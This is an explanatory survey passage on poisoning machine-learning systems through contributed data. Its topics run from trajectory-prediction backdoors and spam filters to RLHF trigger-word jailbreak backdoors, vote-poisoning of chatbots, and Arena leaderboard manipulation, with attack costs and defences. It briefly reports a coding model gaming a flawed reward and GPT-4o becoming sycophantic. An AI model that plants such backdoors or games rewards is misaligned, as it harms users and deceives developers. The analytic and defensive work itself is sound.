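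Generating synthetic examples made the damage worse here, although some earlier work had suggested it would remove the effect of poison, because a generator tends to reproduce the most common features of its data. The shapes came from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed objects, so they lacked the clutter and missing surfaces of scans made on a road. The experiment tested an availability attack, not a backdoor. A poisoned share of 40% is far more than most contributors could supply, but at 10% the extra misses were already 6.4% with synthetic shapes, compared with 1.2% without them.

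Physical objects can fool lidar systems as well. Gupta and Passerone describe 3D-printed polyhedrons that detection models mistook for vehicles. The attack targets a trained model, so it doesn't show that a fleet's recordings of such an object would affect what a model learns in training.

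## Can other road users poison what a car learns about traffic?

A self-driving car has to predict where other vehicles will be in a few seconds so that it can plan around them. This is called **trajectory prediction**. A model takes in the recent movement of nearby road users and a map of the lanes, and outputs a likely path for each road user. If it predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in, the planning software may brake before that happens.

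*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model at Waymo. The model receives five seconds of history, including each road user's position, heading and speed, and forecasts the next 11 seconds. To make training examples, the researchers took 30-second segments from recordings of human safety drivers and slid a window along each segment in steps of 1.5 seconds. The recordings show what each vehicle did next, so nobody has to label that by hand.

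Let $X$ be a vehicle's past path, $Y$ the path it then took, $\ell$ the lanes on the map and $F$ the model's forecast. Training looks for the parameters

$$\theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(X_i, \ell_i; \theta),\, Y_i\big).$$

Anyone who drives near a recording car supplies both $X$ and $Y$. A driver who always weaves slightly before turning right contributes examples in which a weave predicts a right turn, and the label is correct every time. Drivers don't control $\ell$, which comes from the map.

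Baniodeh and colleagues also looked briefly at whether recordings of other people's driving can improve how a self-driving car drives. If makers train cars this way, other drivers could influence the car's manoeuvres as well as its forecasts.

### A manoeuvre as the trigger

*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a way of driving. The attacker takes a recorded scene, picks the vehicle nearest the self-driving car, and slightly alters that vehicle's past path, keeping it to one a real car could follow. The attacker then gives the vehicle a malicious future path, such as a turn towards the self-driving car.

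On the original map, that turn might take the vehicle out of its lane or off the road, and a person checking the data could spot it. The researchers therefore bend the lanes on the map until the malicious path stays on the road and follows the lane's direction. If their coordinates are in metres, the published settings can move a lane sideways by up to 11.5 metres at a point about 33 metres from where the bend starts.

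The paper describes the poisoned training examples inconsistently. In its overview, they contain the trigger manoeuvre, but in its equations they combine ordinary movement with bent lanes, and the trigger appears only when the finished model is in use. The discussion of defences matches the equations. If the equations are right, the attacker has to find bends that teach the model to misread a manoeuvre that isn't in its training data.

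They find these bends by **gradient alignment**. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ be the developer's loss on the poisoned data and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$ the attacker's loss, which is low when the model forecasts the malicious path after the trigger. The attacker adjusts the bends to minimise

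$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}}{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{A}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the attacker's loss as follows:

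$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}(\theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}.$$

When the gradients point the same way, the last product is positive, and the developer's ordinary training also advances the attacker's goal. The attacker can compute this on a stand-in model without retraining it for every candidate bend. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues made 250 adjustments and retrained the stand-in only occasionally. They also poisoned examples with large gradients, because these change the model most.

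They tested the attack on two public datasets and poisoned 5% of the training examples in each (about 1,600 of 32,000 in nuScenes and 10,300 of 206,000 in Argoverse). The stand-in always had a different design from the model under attack. The table shows the average distance in metres between the forecast and the true path. Where the researchers tried several stand-ins, it shows the results for the one with the highest success rate.

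| Model (dataset) | Clean model | Poisoned model, ordinary traffic | Poisoned model, trigger present | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT (Argoverse) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 | 91.1% |
| TNT (Argoverse) | 0.95 | 1.14 | 3.61 | 90.7% |
| LaneGCN (Argoverse) | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.92 | 89.2% |
| MMTransformer (Argoverse) | 0.70 | 1.49 | 3.05 | 80.0% |
| LaPred (nuScenes) | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 77.0% |
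| PGP (nuScenes) | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.67 | 74.2% |

An attack counted as a success if the poisoned model's error was more than a metre larger than the clean model's. A typical car can drift about a metre from the centre of an urban lane before it crosses the line. This measure counts any large error, even if the forecast doesn't follow the path the attacker chose. The experiments tested only the forecasts, so they don't show how a car would react to them.

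The backdoor was harder to notice in some models than in others. HiVT's error in ordinary traffic rose by only 9 centimetres, but MMTransformer's more than doubled, which a developer would probably investigate.

An attacker who could see only half of the training data still succeeded 86.1% of the time against HiVT. The researchers report that success rises with the number of attacking vehicles and the poisoning budget. However, the paper gives the same sixteen success rates for one to four vehicles as for budgets of 5% to 50%, so at least one set is presumably a copying error.

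As a defence, the researchers capped the size of gradients during training and added random noise to them. This reduced the attack's success rate only from 91.1% to 88.5% for HiVT and from 78.6% to 74.0% for MMTransformer. They argue that smoothing the recorded paths would not help, because the trigger manoeuvre is not in the training data.

### Braking behind somebody else's car

An attacker can also use one car to make a model mispredict another. Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, tested this on nuScenes with a model called AutoBot. They edited scenes to pair a trigger vehicle's behaviour with a false future in which a nearby target vehicle either braked or curved to the right. They measured how close the poisoned model's forecasts came to that false future. For comparison, a clean model's forecasts were 3.5 metres from the true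 path on average.

A trigger consisting only of a car's position, 25 metres ahead of or behind the target, worked poorly. With 10% of the data poisoned, forecasts were still 5.6 to 5.9 metres from the false path. The researchers think this is because the clean data contain many cases where a car is in the same position and nothing unusual happens next.

Braking at a random position was no better. Even with 30% of the data poisoned, the forecasts were 4.1 metres from the false path, and the error in ordinary traffic rose above 5 metres. A rarer pattern, in which the trigger car slows, speeds up and slows again, reduced the distance from the false path to 2.9 metres and the error in ordinary traffic to 3.8 metres. A trigger car that copied another car's movements also worked well, but the attacker would have to coordinate two vehicles.

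The most practical trigger combined braking with position, and it worked with 5% of the data poisoned. When the false future was braking, the trigger increased the gap between the forecast and what the target did from 3.5 to 6.7 metres. When it was a curve, the gap grew to 4.6 metres. The trigger car could be behind the target, where it should have little effect on what the target does next.

Messaoud and colleagues also tried to detect the poison by checking for vehicles that leave the road. This helped reveal the curve, which raised the share of off-road paths from 5% to 9% when 10% of the data were poisoned, but it didn't reveal the braking. Hiding three quarters of the other vehicles during training weakened the backdoor when 10% of the data were poisoned, but had much less effect when 30% were.

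Their main proposal is to group similar future paths with a clustering algorithm and have a person inspect a few from each group. With 5% of the examples poisoned, fewer than 200 inspections gave a 99% chance of seeing at least one false path. Random checks would do as well by that measure. If a share $f$ of the examples is poisoned, the chance that $n$ random ones include no poisoned example is $(1-f)^n$, which falls below 1% after 90 checks when $f$ is 5%. Clustering probably helps mainly by putting similar paths side by side, since one braking car among 90 ordinary scenes looks normal. At a poisoned share of 0.001%, a random search would need about 460,000 checks for the same 99% chance.

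### Which of these attacks could someone drive?

The attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues requires access to the dataset because it bends the lanes on the map, which nobody can do by driving. A driver who actually performed the odd manoeuvre and then turned towards a recording car would not need bent lanes, because the path would be real. That would be a different attack, with the trigger in the training data, and the study didn't test it.

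The backdoor from Messaoud and colleagues is closer to something people could stage. One driver would brake behind an accomplice, who would then turn right, and they would repeat this near cars that are recording. Later, when one of them braked behind a stranger, the self-driving car would predict that the stranger was about to turn right. The researchers mention that an attacker could record their own driving to supply both the trigger and the response. In the experiments, though, they edited existing recordings, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would still work despite imperfect driving, errors in the car's tracking of other vehicles, or the manufacturer's choice of training clips.

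A system that learns what the recording car itself should do is harder to poison, because the label is that car's own action, which other drivers can influence but not choose. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, trained such a system in a simulator to turn left suddenly when two cars passed it at the same time, one on each side. With 10% of the data poisoned, this trigger made the simulated car fail to reach its destination every time. But the attacker also edited the car's recorded actions and the rewards it received for them, as a dishonest annotation company could.

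Chen and colleagues found that a single passing car also set off this backdoor unless they added counterexamples, in which one car passed and the simulated car drove on normally. An attacker who could influence the training data only by driving would have to stage these counterexamples too. Otherwise the fault would show up in everyday traffic, where the maker would have many chances to notice it.

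*BadDreamer* (2026) describes a poisoning attack on models that generate the next frames of a driving video. The attacker inserts an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames of a clip and leaves the next four unchanged, so the model learns that such riders vanish. Nobody could stage this on a road, because a real rider would still be there in the later frames.

Evasion can also produce a wrong forecast. The attack in *DTP-Attack* (2026) misleads an already trained model by changing a vehicle's path.

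### How many encounters would it take?

Most poisoning studies have the attacker alter 10–30% of the training data, according to *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Even 5% would be very hard to reach by driving, since it would mean altering about 27 million of the 541 million training examples that Baniodeh and colleagues used.

Suppose the trigger manoeuvre lasts two seconds. With five seconds of history and a window that moves 1.5 seconds at a time, about two examples from each encounter contain the whole manoeuvre. The number of encounters needed is then

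$$\frac{0.05 \times 541{,}000{,}000}{2} \approx 13.5 \text{ million}.$$

A driver who performed the manoeuvre beside a recording car every five minutes, eight hours a day, would manage 96 encounters a day and need about 386 years. A thousand drivers would need nearly five months. Both estimates assume that the maker keeps every recording. But Waymo's researchers removed duplicates and selected for variety, which would probably discard many near-identical scenes.

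The attack becomes much easier if it depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In nuScenes, 5% is 1,609 examples. At two examples per encounter, the same driver would need about 800 encounters, which would take a little over eight days. The experiments on trajectory prediction can't show which calculation is right, because they varied the poisoned share without varying the amount of clean data.

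As with text, whether the poisoning works probably depends on how rare the trigger is. Clean data contain plenty of ordinary braking, which would dilute a braking trigger, but hardly any strange sequences of movements by two cars, so a trigger of that kind would be diluted less.

### When the attacker owns one of the cars

In **federated learning**, cars train copies of a model on their own recordings and send the updated parameters to a server, which averages them into a new shared model. The recordings stay in the cars, which saves bandwidth and protects privacy. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) reports that Toyota and Ford have explored the method. An attacker who controls a participating car's software can edit the car's data or send any parameters they like, so they no longer have to influence a recording from outside.

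Garg and colleagues simulated 40 cars that learned to predict their own path from a camera image. Four of the cars were malicious. The server picked ten cars at random in each of 30 rounds, so on average about 70% of rounds would include at least one malicious car.

One of their attacks, FLStealth, aims to ruin the shared model. Each malicious car trains an honest model $\theta_H$ and then a harmful one $\theta_B$, using the loss

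$$-\kappa\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B) + \text{MSE}(\theta_H, \theta_B).$$

The first term rewards bad predictions. The second, the mean squared difference between the two sets of parameters, keeps the harmful update similar to an honest one, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. Without a defence, the model's test error rose from 3.1 to about 340 billion. Defences that reject unusual-looking updates often accepted harmful ones, and under one of these defences the error still reached 484. A defence that tested each update on the server's own images kept the error at 3.0.

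That test is less useful against a backdoor, because a backdoored model performs well on ordinary images. In the other attack, the malicious cars added a red square to 30% of their images and changed the recorded path to end in a right turn. On average, this poisoned 3% of all the training data. With no defence, the square increased the error only from 3.19 to 3.52. The attack moved only the last five of the path's 17 points, so an average over all of them understates the change. None of the six defences removed the backdoor completely.

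The researchers also tried a photograph of a road with a person holding up a computer screen showing the square, and the model predicted a right turn when the intended direction was left. This is a single example, and the trigger was an object, not a manoeuvre. The attack used a tenth of the cars, which would be 100,000 in a fleet of a million.

### Faked traffic on live maps

Navigation services also learn about traffic from other people's movements, though usually through phone data. The Irish Times' *Berlin artist ‘hacks’ Google Maps to cause fake traffic alert* describes a video, published in 2020, of the artist Simon Weckert pulling a cart with 99 smartphones through the centre of Berlin, past Google's offices. All the phones were running Google Maps, which showed the nearly empty streets as jammed. According to The Next Web, Weckert pulled the cart the previous summer and released the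 video for Google Maps' 15th birthday.

Google Maps estimates traffic from how many phones are on a street and how fast they move, so a slow-moving group of phones looks like a queue of cars. Gadgets 360 cautioned that Weckert had shared few details and could have faked the video. Deseret News reported that Google responded with a joke about people using Maps by "car or cart or camel", which doesn't establish whether the video was real.

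Better evidence comes from controlled tests of Waze, a navigation app owned by Google. For *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), Wang, Wang and colleagues sent the app false locations from simulated phones. They ran the tests on remote roads in the early hours and stopped if a real user came near. On an empty road, one slow virtual car was enough to create a traffic jam on the map.

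To find out how many fake cars it takes to outvote real ones, the researchers mixed slow and fast virtual cars and inferred a formula that fits the speeds Waze displayed:

$$v_{\text{Waze}} = \frac{n_{\text{maj}}\,v_{\text{maj}} + n_{\text{min}}\,\bar{v}}{n_{\text{maj}} + n_{\text{min}}}.$$

Here $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\text{min}}$ are the sizes of the larger and smaller groups, $v_{\text{maj}}$ is the larger group's speed and $\bar{v}$ is the average speed of all the cars. Three cars at 10 mph and one at 30 mph average 15 mph, but the formula gives 11.25 mph. An attacker with a majority therefore has more influence than under a simple average. Getting a majority was easy, since one ordinary server could run 1,000 virtual cars. Waze sent drivers on a detour when the fake jam made their route look slower.

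Both cases temporarily altered live information. A fake jam on Waze disappeared within half an hour if no other cars passed, and within about five minutes once normal speeds returned. The effect could last longer if a service stored the false speeds and later trained a model on them to predict how busy a road usually is, but neither Weckert nor Wang and colleagues tested this.

Wang and colleagues proposed that phones confirm they have been near each other by exchanging short Wi-Fi signals. Simulated phones can't do this with real ones, so they would form a separate group that the service could detect. The check would be less useful against Weckert's method, because his 99 phones were real and reported their true location.

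## What happens when a system keeps learning from its users?

A fake jam on Waze disappears soon after traffic moves normally again, because the map depends on recent data. Other services store data on what their users do and retrain on it weekly, daily or even every few hours. For example, spam filters learn from the mail people receive and report, and some language models learn from votes on their answers.

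One round of this loop is

$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t,\; D_t \cup P_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model now in service, $D_t$ is what honest users do with it, $P_t$ is what the attacker does, and $U$ is the developer's update. Someone who poisons a scraped dataset has to choose every example in advance and may wait months to learn whether it worked. In this loop, the attacker can try out $\theta_t$ like any other customer, see what the last round changed, and then choose $P_t$.

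Honest users react to $\theta_t$ as well, so a successful attack also changes the honest data in the next round. This helps the attacker if people click on whatever the service now recommends, and hurts the attacker if people complain.

### Teaching a spam filter to block good mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email, but the organisation always correctly labels it as spam, which makes this a clean-label attack.

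SpamBayes gives each word a score,

$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{s + h},$$

where $s$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h$ is the share of good messages that do. A score near 1 suggests spam. After an adjustment for rare words, the filter combines up to 150 of the most telling scores and marks the message as good, spam or unsure.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in ten of the good messages and one of the spam messages. Its spam score is 0.09. If the attacker sends 101 emails that contain the word, its score rises to 0.91. A word that appears in 100 good messages and ten spam messages also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises it only to 0.52. As with the triggers and false claims in earlier sections, the attacker has more influence where there is less clean data.

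An attacker who doesn't know which words the victim's mail contains can send emails that include tens of thousands of words. Nelson and colleagues used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. When these emails made up 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages, the spam filter misclassified 36% of good mail. Users might then turn the filter off, which would let all the spam through.

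The attack was larger than the 1% figure implies, because each email was very long. At 2%, the attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so at 1% they contained about three times as many. Refusing to train on very long messages would probably have stopped this version of the attack.

A second attack aimed to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words and added 300 such emails to an inbox of 5,000 messages (6%, though the paper gives 16%), the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages. The researchers tested only 20 targets.

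The same paper also tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse. This defence caught all the dictionary attack emails and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the second attack, because that attack changes how the filter treats a message that hasn't arrived yet.

### Mass reports to Gmail

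Gmail's users can also influence the labels, by reporting a message as spam or as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), who worked on preventing abuse at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift the filter's boundary in their favour. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

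Bursztein's account is good evidence that attackers try to poison deployed systems, but it doesn't include how many reports they sent or whether Gmail's filter got worse. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so an attacker who skewed one part might still fail to get spam delivered.

Among other remedies, Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. He also warns that when services restrict what each account or internet address can do, attackers buy more of both, which black markets routinely sell.

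### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot, on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. It is unclear whether Tay's model was learning from users during those hours, although people often cite it as a case of data poisoning. Tay would repeat a message if a user asked it to, which requires no learning. It may also have stored phrases from conversations and reused them, which would be closer to retrieval than to training.

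Microsoft blamed the behaviour of its chatbot Tay on a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but its public apology did not explain how the attack worked. The incident is good evidence that strangers will work together to corrupt a public chatbot. Without that explanation, though, it is weak evidence about what their messages can do to a model's parameters.

### Linking one video to another

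Shopping and video sites often suggest items that other people viewed in the same session. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang and Gong, 2017) showed how to exploit this with a program that repeatedly opens the attacker's item and another item one after the other. The site counts these as paired visits and treats the two items as likely to appeal to the same people.

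According to a 2010 paper on YouTube's recommender that Yang and Gong cite, the site measured the similarity of videos $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_i\,w_j},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of paired visits, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are each video's total views. Beside each video, it recommended the ones with the highest similarity. Dividing by total views stops very popular videos from appearing in every list, but it also means that a few paired visits count for a lot when a video has few views.

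The invented numbers below show the effect for a popular video, A, which has 10,000 views.

| Video | Total views | Visits paired with A | Similarity to A (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0 |
| C | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Attacker's video, before | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's video, after 10 fake paired visits | 110 | 10 | 9.1 |

Ten fake visits put the attacker's video ahead of B, which has ten times as many real ones, and six would be enough. Amazon's published method divides by the square root of $w_i w_j$ instead, which favours unpopular items less, so the attacker would need 26 fake visits. YouTube also excluded videos with very few views, so the attacker's video would first need enough views to qualify.

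Yang and Gong tested the attack on the real sites for three weeks, using one computer and a service costing about $10 a month that disguised its internet address. On YouTube, they made about 2,400 fake paired visits every 12 hours and played each video for about three minutes so that the visits would count. The 20 videos they tried to promote each ended up, on average, in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which had over 600,000 views between them.

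The attacker used the feedback loop to adjust the targets. Every 12 hours, the program checked which lists the promoted videos had entered and replaced targets on which the attack had failed for two or more rounds. Changes took one or two days to show up, so the attacker learned fairly quickly whether each attempt had worked. Once a video is on a list, real viewers may click on it, and their paired visits could keep it there after the attacker stops.

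The researchers chose videos with 500 to 10,000 views. More popular videos required more fake visits, because the videos recommended beside them tended to be popular too and to have more real paired visits. The attack also worked on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, though a smaller share of attempts succeeded on eBay. eBay didn't show how many views an item had, so attackers had to estimate the numbers and wasted some visits.

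These results apply to the sites as they were in about 2016. By then, Google researchers had described a neural network for recommending YouTube videos, and Yang and Gong left open whether their attack would work on it. Other researchers have since designed attacks on neural-network recommenders, in which fake users submit carefully chosen ratings.

### Poisoned instructions and judgements

Instruction tuning is one way language models learn from people's contributions after pre-training. A developer fine-tunes the model on sample requests and good answers, so a contributor can supply both the input and the output. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors that made a model produce negative or degenerate text about a chosen subject. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) summarises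 the attack as needing around 100 poisoned examples.

Rando and Tramèr attacked preference data, which gives people less control because they only choose the better of two answers. A separate **reward model** learns to predict these choices. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The attacker in this study is one of the people hired to judge answers. They write harmful requests that end with a secret trigger word and mark the more harmful answer to each as the safer one. They want the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present and refuse them otherwise. The researchers simulated this attack by altering a public dataset of judgements from Anthropic and using it to train versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

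The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, it scored the safer answer higher in about 75% of test pairs. With 0.5% of the judgements (212) poisoned, this fell to 44% when the trigger was present, and with 4% poisoned, it fell to about 30%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed the same even with 10% poisoned, so routine tests would not have revealed the problem.

The attacker had to poison about 5% of the judgements, or roughly 2,100, to get the backdoor into the language model itself. During reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers and the reward model judges them, so the attacker can influence training only through the corrupted reward model and the prompts they wrote earlier, which the researchers assumed the developer would reuse. The attacker needed less poisoned data when the developer trained for longer or when the attack targeted a single subject, such as murder.

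A stranger on the web would have no hope of supplying 5% of the comparisons, but a hired annotator on a small project might. If each comparison takes two minutes, 2,100 of them take 70 hours. The developer could make this harder by having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, as Rando and Tramèr suggest.

### One user's votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how an ordinary chatbot user can get a model to produce a false statement and then reward it for doing so. The attacker supplies a true statement and a false one, asks the model to choose between them at random, then upvotes the false one and downvotes the true one. This gets around an apparent protection, which is that users can vote only on answers the model writes.

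The random choice matters because of how training uses votes. The researchers mainly used a method called KTO, whose loss is

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \; 1 - \sigma\big(\beta f\,(r - z)\big), \qquad r = \log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}.$$

Here $f$ is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and $r$ compares the answer's probability under the model in training, $p_{\text{new}}$, with its probability under the original model, $p_{\text{old}}$. The term $z$ corrects for how far the model has moved overall, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss by making upvoted answers more likely. Giving the model a choice between two answers keeps the false one possible but not certain. If the original model were already certain to give the false answer, its probability could not rise and the upvote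 would barely change the model. If the model never gave it, the attacker would have nothing to upvote.

The researchers tested this on an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 votes, 200 of them from the attacker. They then checked how often the model gave the attacker's answer when it wasn't instructed to choose at random.

| Planted content | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended requests |
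|---|---|---|
| Invented animal presented as real | Rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker also included the question | No lasting change |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | No lasting change |
| Code that skips a security check | Rose to 53% | 60% of solutions |

The difference between the last two columns matters because people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. For the animal and the financial news, the model went back to its usual open-ended answers in tests with up to 2,000 poisoned votes out of 5,000. When the researchers poisoned 5,000 votes out of 10,000, it gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. One user could not supply anywhere near half of all votes, so the claim that one person can plant facts for everyone is not well supported for ordinary conversation.

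The result for code is more worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does sometimes than to teach it a new fact. Insecure code is common in training data, so a small shift in preference is enough to make it the model's usual answer.

The attack also had less effect under DPO, a common method that trains on pairs of answers. The researchers call the effects comparable, but they report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. All the votes were simulated, and the researchers note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

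### Products that train on live use

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a single key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and that the company keeps training it on which suggestions people accept. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain says most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work, and release new models every few months.

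In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If people accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the average reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so training encourages the model to show suggestions that people accept more than a quarter of the time.

The same example shows roughly how many acceptances an attacker would need. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain insecure suggestion 10% of the time. If the attacker's accounts always accept it and make up a share $a$ of its views, the acceptance rate is $a + 0.1(1-a)$, which passes 25% when $a$ is more than one sixth. The attacker would need more than 200,000 acceptances for a suggestion that honest users see a million times between updates, but only 11 for one they see 50 times.

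This calculation treats each suggestion separately, but a real model also learns from people's reactions to similar suggestions. Cursor's actual reward is also more complicated. The attacker can accept only what Tab offers, so they would have to write code that leads Tab to make the insecure suggestion.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), reports that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version and converts their responses into rewards. It tests the new version for significant regressions before release and also monitors the model's behaviour.

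These safeguards can catch general damage, but a backdoor or a preference for one insecure pattern could pass tests that don't look for it. Neither post discusses users who give dishonest feedback. Cursor may have defences it hasn't described, and neither post suggests that anyone has attacked its models this way.

Jackson and colleagues describe flaws in their rewards that changed Composer's behaviour. At one point, the reward penalised bad edits but not clarifying questions, so the model began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Without a fix, it would have edited code far less often. The company noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A steep fall in edits is much easier to notice than a change in how the model writes one kind of network request.

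OpenAI also periodically updates its models using feedback from its users, according to Hillel and colleagues. They refer to the company's 2025 account of how GPT-4o became sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. Even without an attacker, honest votes can evidently push a model in a direction its maker doesn't want.

### One voice among millions

Millions of honest users can outvote a dishonest one only when they vote on the same thing, though developers often assume that their number alone is enough protection. As with false claims on web pages, the attacker's share of the data on one subject matters most. An attacker's 200 votes are 1% of the total if 20,000 other people rate answers about a common medicine, but 95% if only ten other people rate answers about a small local company.

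Hillel and colleagues found that with 100 poisoned votes about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. They suggest that votes on unrelated subjects don't cancel the attacker's because they push the parameters in unrelated directions.

A simplified version of training shows why more data may not help. Each step averages the gradients $g_i$ of a batch of $B$ examples and moves the parameters by $\eta$ times that average. If $k$ poisoned examples are spread over one pass through the data, their combined contribution is

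$$-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i .$$

The total number of examples does not appear in this formula, so the attacker's contribution stays the same size if the developer collects more clean votes and trains for more steps. Larger batches shrink the contribution, unless the developer also raises $\eta$, as many do. Cursor says live training of Composer requires large batches because the feedback is noisy, and these batches may also dilute an attacker's influence.

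Honest users correct some kinds of poisoning better than others. If an attacker teaches a coding model to write programs that crash, users will reject them, and the next update will undo some of the damage. Code that skips a security check usually runs well, so many users will accept it, and their approval reinforces the behaviour the attacker taught.

If a service counts only a few votes from each account, a single account becomes much less useful to an attacker, but the attacker can open more. With a limit of five votes per account, an attacker needs 40 accounts to cast 200 votes. When Yang and Gong found that eBay gave much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors, they registered ten accounts by hand and continued with those. How well a limit protects a service therefore depends on how well the service can tell real users from fake ones.

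## Can contributed data make a bad model look good?

An attacker with many accounts can also make a model look better or worse in a public test without changing the model. Outsiders can influence an evaluation by voting on the results, supplying the questions, or putting the same false pattern into both the training and test data.

The best-known evaluation based on votes is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and counts the vote towards a public ranking. Companies use this ranking in their marketing, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Gamblers also watch it, and Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* reports that trading on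 AI questions at prediction markets reached about $20 million in one month. Someone could therefore profit from moving a model up by one place.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena gives each model a rating. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A's answer is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives a 91% chance.

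In the Elo system, each new result changes the ratings straight away:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S - P),$$

where $S$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, $P$ is the predicted chance that A wins, and $K$ sets the size of the step. Suppose A has 1300 points, B has 1340 and $K$ is 4. A's predicted chance is 44.3%. If the voter prefers A, it gains $4 \times (1 - 0.443) \approx 2.2$ points and B loses the same number.

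Arena began with this method but now fits all the ratings to all the votes at once, choosing the ratings that make the recorded results most likely. Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 battles against opponents rated 1300, so its own rating is also 1300. If an attacker adds 1,000 wins and the opponents' ratings stay the same, the new rating is

$$1300 + 400 \log_{10} \frac{5000 + 1000}{5000} \approx 1332.$$

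If the model already had 100,000 votes, the same 1,000 wins would add only about 3 points. Honest votes dilute dishonest ones because both are about the same model, whereas clean text doesn't dilute a rare trigger in this way because it seldom contains the trigger.

### Recognising an anonymous model

To vote for a particular model, an attacker has to know which answer came from it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, first tried the prompt "Who are you?", which revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time. However, Arena already discarded votes when an answer named the model.

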